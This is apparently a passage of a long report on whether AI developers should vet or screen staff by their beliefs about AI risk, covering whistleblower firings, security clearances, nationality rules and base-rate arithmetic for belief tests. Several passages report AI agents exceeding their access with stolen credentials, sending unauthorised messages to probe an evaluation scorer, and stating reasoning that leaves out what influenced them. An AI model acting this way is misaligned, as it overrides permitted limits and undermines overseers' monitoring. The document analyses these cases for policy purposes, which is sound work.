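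A rule about contact with outsiders can affect employees unevenly even when the company enforces it in good faith. Brandt expects advanced AI to seek power, which gives him a reason to talk to independent auditors that Abbott lacks. He will have more chances to break the rule, so a strict employer could lose its pessimists even if it never asks employees for their predictions.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State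 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The three dismissed researchers think the arrangement gives assessors less access than Sam Altman had promised, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Korbak had already said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties, and a list of approved employees is unlikely to reassure them.

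Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI concerns speech more directly. Kim, an engineer, says that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly warning that the company's chatbot, Grok, lacked safeguards. He was about to give a presentation on safety to the company's leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Kim mainly blames Ba, saying that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that the only reason Ba gave was that they should go their "separate ways". Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when these reports appeared, so the reports contain only Kim's allegations.

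Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that Ba told Kim he did not care about AI safety because "AI will kill us all anyway." If Ba said this and meant it, he expected a worse outcome than Balesni did but drew the opposite conclusion about how to work. In that case, an employer who tried to screen out careless people by asking whether AI was dangerous would have let him through.

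### People who build AI despite the warnings

People who dismiss the danger are more likely to face stigma than to lose their jobs. Katja Grace, lead author on AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, included "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions" in a list of ways to slow AI down in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She hoped that broad condemnation would influence people's choice of jobs, laboratories' policies and national laws.

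Grace targets what people do, so stigma against building advanced AI would affect Abbott and Brandt alike, because they work for the same developer, but not a retired professor who thinks the worry absurd. In practice, though, the stigma probably hurts people most when they half agree with it. A developer might have 1,000 staff, of whom 300 share Brandt's fears. If condemnation persuades 150 of those 300 to resign, but only 35 of the other 700, the worried share of the staff falls from 30% to about 18%. The campaigners could reply that the developer has also lost 185 people and may struggle to replace them, which is what they wanted. Whether that outcome justifies losing so many worried staff depends on how much the remaining staff can slow or redirect the work. People who fear AI disagree about that too, as Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay suggest.

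### People who think a machine may feel something

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful language when he came to believe that it was sentient. He told his managers, who looked into the claim and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff, and Google put him on paid leave. In June 2022 he told his story to the Washington Post and published a transcript of his conversations with the system. Google dismissed him the following month. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded", but said it dismissed him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies.

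The order of events supports Google to some extent, because Lemoine kept his job after he told his managers what he believed and lost it after he went outside the company. Attitudes in the industry have softened since then. In 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to study whether AI models might have welfare that matters morally, and in 2025 he told the New York Times that he thought there was about a 15% chance that some current system was conscious. Coyle could presumably share her views at Anthropic without surprising anyone.

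Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told CNBC in November 2025 that people should not be doing research into AI consciousness. In an essay that August, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of an inner life without having one. He expected many users to believe such systems were conscious and to campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship, and he called work on model welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He also told Wired that a system with desires and goals of its own starts to look like an independent being instead of something that serves people.

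Suleyman makes two different recommendations. Asking companies not to build machines that imitate desire is a conduct rule, and Abbott, Brandt and Coyle could all follow it. Discouraging research on consciousness is closer to a belief test, because hardly anyone would spend years studying whether machines are conscious without thinking they might be. His fear that false beliefs about machines will spread and do harm is reasonable. But if he is right that machines only appear conscious, the researchers who have examined that appearance carefully are best able to explain this to the public. Suleyman did not call for anyone's dismissal in the essay or the interviews.

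### The competence argument

Google and OpenAI both defended their dismissals by pointing to conduct. A more ambitious argument treats the belief itself as proof that a person can't do the job. A bridge engineer who denied metal fatigue would be unfit to design bridges, however honest and hard-working he was. An AI engineer who denies that advanced systems develop dangerous drives, the argument goes, is unfit in the same way. Written out, it has two premises:

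1. Someone who denies an established way in which a structure fails is unfit to design that structure.
2. Dangerous drives are an established way in which advanced AI fails.

If both premises are true, someone who denies that advanced AI would have dangerous drives is unfit to design it. People who make the comparison with bridges tend not to state the second premise, although most of the disagreement is about it.

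Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, studied it in the 1850s and 1860s by loading axles repeatedly until they broke. Anyone with a suitable machine and enough steel bars can repeat the experiment and plot the load against the number of cycles a bar survives. Bridge designers rely on these curves, and an engineer who rejected them would have to explain the test results some other way.

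"Dangerous drives" could mean two things, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. The modest claim is that trained systems sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, and break rules to reach them. An engineer who denied that in late 2026 would be ignoring evidence from his own industry. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, and that the company's spokesman replied that "every major AI lab" had run into the same challenge. The strong claim is that advanced systems will tend to seek power until humanity has lost all of it. Nobody can test that with repeated experiments, because the systems in question don't exist yet. Thorstad and Tarsney have studied the theoretical arguments closely, and both find that they are not enough to establish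 the strong claim.

So the competence argument works against someone who denies the modest claim, but not against someone who denies the strong one. Even the argument from the modest claim needs care, because an engineer who privately thinks fatigue is a myth could still follow the bridge code exactly and build bridges that stand. Abbott is a little like that engineer, since she runs safety tests she thinks are pointless.

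A defender of the argument can point out that bridge engineers have a code only because earlier engineers learned from failures. Much of the work in AI safety is still deciding what to test for, and someone who expects to find nothing may look in fewer places. That is a good reason to be careful about who designs the tests. But an employer can check whether Abbott does this by looking at what her past tests missed, which is better evidence than her general opinion of AI.

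### What experts believe

Experts do not overwhelmingly accept the strong claim, so an employer cannot cite expert consensus as a reason to treat it as settled without a decisive experiment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those who gave 10% may still have thought such an outcome unlikely. Only about 15% of those invited responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer.

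About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so about a third of all respondents (68% × 48%) held both views. A hiring manager who had to sort applicants into those who think AI is harmless and those who think it is dangerous could not easily place these people in either group.

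For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how much they knew about the arguments. Only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence". An employer who required familiarity with the term would have turned away the other 79%, including some who had probably met the idea under another name.

Field also found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even if everyone who knew the term was among them, at least 57% of the experts accepted the concern without having heard of one of the main theses behind it. Others, such as Müller and Cannon, know the standard argument for extinction risk well and reject it.

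The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with concepts like instrumental convergence. He takes this to suggest that explaining the basic concepts better would help. He may be right, but their lack of concern could also have caused their unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary don't usually read much about it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

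An employer worried about ignorance can ask about knowledge directly. Abbott's manager could ask her to explain why a system with an innocent goal might resist being switched off, and what she would expect to observe if it did. If she couldn't answer, she could learn the material in a few days. If she explained the argument well and still thought it mistaken, she would have shown the understanding that the bridge comparison calls for, and she and her manager would merely disagree. A licensing body could put the same question in an exam.

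### A majority rule in 2015, 2022 and today

Suppose an AI developer hired only people who agreed with the majority of their field. AI Impacts asked researchers about the same argument in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so their answers can be used to estimate whom this rule would have excluded. The argument, from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a system optimising some quantities will often push quantities left out of its objective to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly. For example, a delivery system designed only to save time might burn any amount of fuel to save a second. If people care about the neglected quantity, the result may be very bad for them. Respondents rated whether this argument pointed to an important problem on a five-point scale.

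In the 2016 survey, the closest to 2015, 39% of respondents chose one of the top two grades. The share was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. The surveys had different respondents, so the small fall between 2022 and 2023 may mean nothing, but the rise after 2016 is large.

Under a rule based on the 2016 result, the developer would have rejected anyone who thought the problem very important, including Brandt and Russell himself. The developer would have accepted Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, who in 2015 compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2022, the same rule would have led the developer to accept Brandt and reject the 42% of respondents who rated the problem less important. A researcher who had always thought the problem moderately important could have been hired in 2016 but not in 2022.

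The threshold the developer chose would have mattered just as much. In the 2016 survey, about 70% of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important. If the rule had required only that view, Russell would have passed that year and the sceptical 30% would have failed. The developer could therefore have used the same survey to exclude either side.

A majority rule also punishes people for changing their minds before their colleagues do. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In May 2023 he left Google and told the New York Times that he no longer thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even further. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within years. Yann LeCun,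 who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both of them, had seen the same progress but did not change his mind. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

All three would pass any sensible test of competence. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, as scientists should when the evidence changes, because the systems improved faster than they had expected. If their jobs had depended on agreeing with the majority opinion of 2015, they would have had a reason to keep quiet. They were persuasive partly because they had spent decades building the technology and had not previously been known for this worry. A developer could update its rule after every survey, but if most developers hired this way, the next survey would include fewer dissenters simply because fewer of them would have jobs in AI.

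A developer applying the rule today would have much better evidence about AI behaviour than it had in 2015. The main source is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). California's attorney general says the attack lasted more than two days and was one of at least 80 such incidents, though no court has yet tested his allegations. METR, which investigated with help from Redwood's Greenblatt, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages without permission.

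METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. On this reading, the agents wanted a good score, in the thin sense that machines want things, and used other people's servers as a means to get it. Brandt could fairly say that instrumental convergence predicts this, because the agents sought access that nobody had told them to value. Abbott could reply that OpenAI had set them a hacking test with safeguards disabled, and that an interest in a scoring program is very different from an interest in ruling the world. The attack is strong evidence for the modest claim about dangerous drives, but weak evidence at best for the strong claim.

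METR's reading also has limits. METR called its investigation brief, and OpenAI restricted the scope to protect its intellectual property. The agents' written reasoning is valuable evidence about their goals, but it can leave out what influenced them. When Anthropic's researchers slipped hints to an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the model mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one. There may also have been more than one motive among the hundreds of agents involved.

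The developer would still have to find out what the majority now believes. After the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of the staff at those companies. If the developer counted signatures as votes, the signatories would be a minority and would be excluded. But many employees who agreed with the letter may not have signed it because they feared for their jobs.

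People who expect danger may also notice it sooner. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. When OpenAI later replayed the attack, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead.

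Better monitoring may not remain possible, because it depends partly on agents writing out their reasoning in words that people can read. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on preserving people's ability to read that reasoning, and Balesni spent the summer before his dismissal arguing against designs that would hide more of it. If developers adopt such designs, Abbott and Brandt will have less evidence to settle their disagreement. A company that removed everyone with Brandt's predictions would lose many of the people most motivated to collect that evidence, which would make it harder to learn whether Abbott was right.

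## Security vetting of staff at AI developers

For decades, governments have vetted people who work with secrets, nuclear reactors and pathogens, checking their backgrounds and reliability before and during the work. They do this to keep out people like Eriksen, the invented researcher who plans to copy a model's weights to an outside server. Some security experts want AI developers to borrow from these vetting systems, so it matters what the systems examine and how far they look into people's opinions.

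### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is the US government's permission to see classified information. An agency or a contractor has to sponsor the applicant, who fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past addresses and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators then check the answers against records and, for higher-level clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them.

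An official called an adjudicator judges the results by the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017. Three of them concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference for a foreign country. The others cover money, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions, crime, personal conduct (mainly dishonesty), outside activities, and the handling of protected information and computer systems. Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and circumstances that reduce it. For example, heavy debt counts against an applicant because someone desperate for money may be easier to bribe, but it counts for less if a divorce or an illness caused it and the applicant is paying it off. An adjudicator who is still in doubt decides against the applicant.

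Checks continue after the government grants a clearance. Automated systems search criminal and financial records, and the holder has to report certain foreign trips and contacts. If the government proposes to refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee gets a written statement of reasons and can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal. But nobody has a right to a clearance, and since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, courts have rarely reviewed the merits of the security judgement.

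The guidelines address beliefs mainly under allegiance. The allegiance guideline states that no positive test for allegiance exists, and lists warning signs instead. These include supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage, terrorism or sedition against the United States, and associating or sympathising with people who use violence or other illegal means to overthrow the government or influence it. Sympathy is a state of mind, so this is partly a test of belief, but it covers only sympathy with people who do or advocate something illegal. Involvement with such people counts for less if it was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest. The guidelines do not disqualify a physicist for thinking that nuclear weapons are immoral, provided that she protects classified information. Adjudicators considered a much wider range of opinions in 1954, when J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

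### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

Some dangerous workplaces need protection from staff who are drunk or having a breakdown as much as from spies. At American nuclear power plants, anyone entering the protected areas without an escort must first pass a psychological assessment and checks of identity, past employment, credit and criminal record. The operator then tests them at random for drugs and alcohol, and trains staff to report worrying changes in each other's behaviour. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, for people who work with nuclear weapons or weapons material, requires medical and psychological evaluations and a yearly review by the supervisor. A manager can take someone off sensitive work immediately while the department looks into a concern.

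Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens come under the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks each person who needs access for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, or involvement with a terrorist organisation or another group that commits intentional violence. For the most dangerous agents, including the Ebola virus, the laboratory must also make its own ongoing assessment of each person's suitability. The government added that requirement in 2012, after the FBI concluded that an Army anthrax researcher had carried out the 2001 letter attacks.

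None of these programmes has a rule about whether workers approve of nuclear power or of research on deadly viruses, but they leave a lot to the judgement of supervisors and psychologists. If a weapons technician said that a nuclear war would do the planet good, a colleague would probably report it, and someone would then have to find out whether the technician was joking, expressing a philosophical view, depressed or planning to cause harm.

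### What AI developers check

Most technology companies use background checks that typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by specialists from security firms, the RAND research institute and elsewhere. Such checks can't show whether an applicant is in contact with a foreign intelligence service or is easy to blackmail.

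Companies also limit what their staff can access. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had restricted how many employees could see or discuss sensitive projects. These limits seem to have been patchy. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work under stricter controls elsewhere. It reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

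Gekker and colleagues want government help with vetting. One option is to extend ordinary clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. Another is to use parts of the clearance investigation, such as the check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. They also suggest that companies set up several internal levels of access, repeat the checks periodically, and look at finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug and alcohol use, employment and social media. They warn that overly strict rules could slow research and deter talented people. The experts they consulted ranked this kind of vetting tenth among the field's priorities for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in their top ten for importance.

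The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. It said the partnerships might include "assisting with personnel vetting". Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the deadline was 3 October.

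The memorandum doesn't define the vetting, so a company could ask for help confirming an applicant's identity or for something close to a full clearance investigation. It also doesn't create any right that a person could enforce against the government. If a company rejected an engineer after a private warning from an official, the engineer might never learn the reason, whereas a contractor's employee who was refused a clearance would at least receive it in writing.

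### The letter of June 2026

On 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a much blunter approach. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. American export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality. It suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access too, as Khawam and Schnabel recount, but those employees kept their jobs. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

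Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that, before this short episode, officials had considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but left the ban out of a June executive order because the industry objected. The settlement does not stop the department from sending a similar letter about the next model.

### The recording device at OpenAI

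On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They did not charge him with espionage, though people often describe this as a spying case.

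Prosecutors' suspicions went beyond the charge. In a court filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. The royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan answered "100", apparently in agreement. According to another filing, described by NDTV, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes prosecutors as saying that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

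Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that by late November prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and said there was trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January. *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the local site Focal News, reported in December that prosecutors wanted the bond revoked.

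Even if the suspect did what prosecutors allege, better vetting might not have kept him out. He had previously worked at Meta (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*), so he had presumably satisfied two large technology companies. Clearance investigators would have asked about the royal, and a truthful answer would have raised a question under the guideline on foreign influence. But an ambitious engineer may well get job offers from his home country, and such an offer alone is not a sign of a crime. The evidence against him came from things people could see: the device and security-camera footage of him near a room he had no authority to use.

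### Nationality as a stand-in for loyalty

The security argument for considering nationality is that a foreign government can often put more pressure on its own citizens than on Americans. It may be able to threaten their relatives, appeal to their patriotism or offer them a good position at home. Some cases fit this argument. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of uploading more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two start-ups in China, one of them his own. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Nationality is also quick to check, whereas investigating someone's foreign contacts can take months, which may be too long for an employer with hundreds of applicants.

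Yet a ban on foreigners fails even in cases that seem suited to it. US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. Ali Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen, but Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) identifies the other man, Ahmad Abouammo, as an American. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that a jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes. A ban would have kept out Alzabarah but not Abouammo. It would also do little against the North Korean operatives whom Gekker and colleagues describe, who use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Because the employers think they are hiring Americans, they need to check that the applicant is the person named on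 the documents.

Alfozan's case shows how awkward it is to draw the line by immigration status. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had been a permanent resident since 2020, and AFP reports that he had a naturalisation interview booked for 6 November. American export rules normally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so an order like the one Anthropic received would probably not have applied to him. He might have become a citizen a few months later without any change in his friendships in Riyadh.

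The older programmes also differ in how they treat foreigners. Clearances are for citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. Nuclear power plants can give unescorted access to foreigners who pass the checks. The pathogen programme excludes nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Saudi Arabia isn't on the list. So Alfozan's nationality would have kept him from getting an ordinary clearance, but would not by itself have kept him out of a nuclear power plant or an Ebola laboratory.

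A broad ban would also deprive companies of skilled researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about as many top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China as in the United States. Many of those educated in China have since become Americans, but a company that lost the rest would struggle to replace them. The June letter applied equally to Canadians and citizens of hostile states, so it did not even use the information that nationality provides.

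Under the published, risk-based framework that Khawam and Schnabel want, export law would still make nationality matter for some jobs, even if no one doubted the employee's loyalty. For example, someone testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon could see controlled information. For judging loyalty, though, nationality is most useful for deciding what to ask. Actual debts, contacts and payments are much better evidence, and investigators can look for them in Americans too.

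### A fourteenth guideline

Neither NSPM-11 nor Gekker and colleagues propose asking staff for their views on machine motives. Gekker and colleagues mention "ideological motivations" as one way an insider might be compromised, alongside financial pressure and foreign recruitment, but their list of things to examine includes nothing about AI. Hendrycks goes further and talks of blocking "utilitarian insider threats", but he doesn't turn this into a criterion an adjudicator could apply.

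If the government added such a criterion anyway, the most helpful precedent would be the guideline on foreign influence, because it can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. For example, someone could put pressure on an applicant through a brother she loves who lives in a hostile country. An employee who thinks a model can suffer may similarly be open to pressure from the model itself. Blake Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and a more capable system's requests to a sympathetic employee could go much further.

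This is a real risk, but the comparison supports asking about ties rather than opinions. Adjudicators ask about the brother, not about whether the applicant thinks foreigners' lives matter. The equivalent question for Coyle is whether she has concealed conversations with the model or done it favours that her managers had refused, and she has done neither.

A criterion about opinions would also fit poorly with the rest of the vetting process. Investigators can find a debt or an arrest in a record, but to learn someone's philosophical views they would have to rely on the applicant, old posts or colleagues' memories of conversations. Even if this information helped identify dangerous people, collecting it would change how people talk at work. Cleared staff already have to report certain foreign contacts, and they might also have to report that they had changed their minds about machine consciousness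 or that Dunne had said something odd at dinner. Brandt, whose job is to warn his managers when a model seems to be seeking power, would have to wonder how each warning would look in his file.

The ways of overcoming a refusal would also make little sense for opinions. An applicant can pay off a debt, stop taking drugs or leave a violent group, but can remedy an opinion only by giving it up or pretending to. At a hearing, an applicant can dispute that he owes money, but Abbott would have to dispute that advanced AI is dangerous, and the judge would have to rule on instrumental convergence.

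Governments could also change which opinions they screen for. An administration worried about recklessness might screen for Abbott's views, while one in a hurry to beat China might screen for Brandt's. Published guidelines and appeals offer some protection, but not much against a determined president. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several political opponents, including Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton.

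### Dunne and Eriksen

Dunne, who would welcome AI successors, would probably pass under the existing guidelines. He has no troubling debts or foreign ties, he obeys the rules and he reports his own mistakes. The allegiance guideline covers people who put another country's interests above those of the United States, and the machines he hopes for are not a country. The guideline might well apply if he joined or cheered on a group that stole models to set them free, because sympathy with people who commit certain crimes can be enough, but at dinner he only expresses a hope and doesn't endorse any crime.

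His chances would be worse in a programme that relied more on supervisors' judgement. An Ebola laboratory would be very unlikely to ignore a scientist who said he would be content with a world without humans. He could explain that he wants humanity to have worthy successors and would see a plague as pure loss, but the laboratory would be right to ask. An AI developer could reasonably question him too before giving him access to model weights. What it learned about his plans and conduct would then be a better basis for a decision than the remark itself.

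Eriksen would fail vetting under almost any of these systems if anyone knew about his plan. He intends to break the rules on protected information and computer systems, and very likely the law. But he has told nobody and has done nothing yet, so investigators have little to find. His bank records might expose him if he wants money from a buyer, but they would show nothing if he is acting out of pity for the model, and he would be unlikely to reveal the plan in an interview.

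Monitoring might catch Eriksen after he acted, but that could be too late, because he needs to copy the weights only once. According to the charges, Ding uploaded files for about a year and had a colleague scan his badge so that he would seem to be in the office. By the time Google confronted him about some uploads in December 2023, he had already taken hundreds of files. Requiring a second person to approve any release of the weights would stop Eriksen more reliably than an alarm that goes off afterwards, and it would work just as well against Abbott or Brandt.

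## Whether a test of beliefs would find the people who would do harm

A test of beliefs might seem more promising than vetting because it could screen for the opinions that lead people to make plans like Eriksen's. Whether it would work is a measurement question, much like whether to test a whole town for a rare disease.

### The arithmetic of a rare danger

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags. The base rate is the share of the whole group who are dangerous.

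An invented company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would sabotage it if they could, a base rate of 0.1%. The company gives everyone a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test flags 4 of the 5 saboteurs and about 250 of the other 4,995 people. So only 4 of the roughly 254 people it flags, or 1.6%, would sabotage the company.

If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, the share of flagged people who are dangerous is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). The table changes one number at a time.

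| Change to the invented example | Saboteurs found | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 5 of 5 | 250 | 2% |
| False positive rate rises to 10% | 4 of 5 | 500 | 0.8% |
| False positive rate falls to 1% | 4 of 5 | 50 | 7% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 4 of 5 | 5 | 44% |
| 50 saboteurs instead of 5 | 40 of 50 | 248 | 14% |
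| 500 saboteurs instead of 5 | 400 of 500 | 225 | 64% |

Lowering the false positive rate improves the last column a lot, while catching every saboteur hardly changes it. But a belief test can't have a very low false positive rate unless the belief is rare, because even a perfect test would flag every harmless person who holds it. Critch guessed that as many as 10% of AI developers might accept human extinction. If he was right, a perfect test for that opinion would flag about 500 people at this company, at least 495 of them harmless. A test for Brandt's fears would do worse. At least 38% of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 38% of this company is 1,900 people.

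### When one saboteur could do enormous harm

Someone who favours screening can accept this arithmetic and still want the test, because an employee it flags is about 16 times as likely as the average employee to be a saboteur. If a saboteur could release a model that killed a million people, a 1.6% chance that an employee is a saboteur would be far too high, and it would be worth losing 250 harmless employees to remove four saboteurs. On the numbers above, excluding everyone the test flags is worthwhile if a saboteur does more than about 62 times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion (250 ÷ 4), and a catastrophe would easily exceed that.

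This is a good argument, but it implies more than its supporters want. One saboteur remains among the 4,746 or so people who passed. If a saboteur does more than about 4,700 times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion, the same reasoning would justify excluding everyone who passed. A million deaths would also exceed that threshold, so the company would have to dismiss everybody. With stakes this high, the company shouldn't let anyone, flagged or not, release the weights alone.

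The supporter can reply that the company has to give the sensitive jobs to someone, so it might as well choose people who passed the test. Suppose 100 jobs involve access to the weights. If the company fills them at random from the whole staff, there is about a 10% chance that at least one goes to a saboteur. If it chooses only from people who passed, the chance falls to about 2%. The company could move people who failed to different work instead of dismissing them, which would harm them less. Screening would be a real gain even if two people already had to approve any release. But the gain depends on the test's sensitivity of 80%, which is an invented figure.

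### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government has faced a similar problem with polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using them to screen staff, and illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of looking more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

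If the examiners fail everyone with even mildly suspicious results, they catch 8 of the 10 spies but also fail 1,598 loyal employees. If they use the same machine but fail only people with very suspicious results, they fail 39 loyal employees and miss 8 of the 10 spies.

Even these results are optimistic. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data, and thought that laboratory studies overstated accuracy in real use. The invented company's test would score about 0.96 on the council's statistical model. At the illustration's error rates, catching 4 of the 5 saboteurs would mean flagging about 800 harmless people instead of 250.

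Most employees who failed the test would be innocent mainly because spies are so rare. The National Research Council also imagined giving the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold, whereas at least 95% of the employees who failed would be innocent of spying. So a polygraph's usefulness to detectives is little evidence that it would work for screening. Spies may also be rarer in reality than in the illustration. The council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, though others may have escaped notice.

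The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. It recommended that agencies that still used them treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that officials who trusted the test too much might relax other precautions. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had suffered after wrongly failing polygraphs, before Congress restricted their use by private employers.

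A second test of the same belief would not solve the problem, because its results would not be independent of the first test's. Dunne would fail both, because he really does hold the opinion. If the invented company could retest the 254 people it had flagged with an independent test that had the same error rates, it would be left with about 3 saboteurs and a dozen harmless people.

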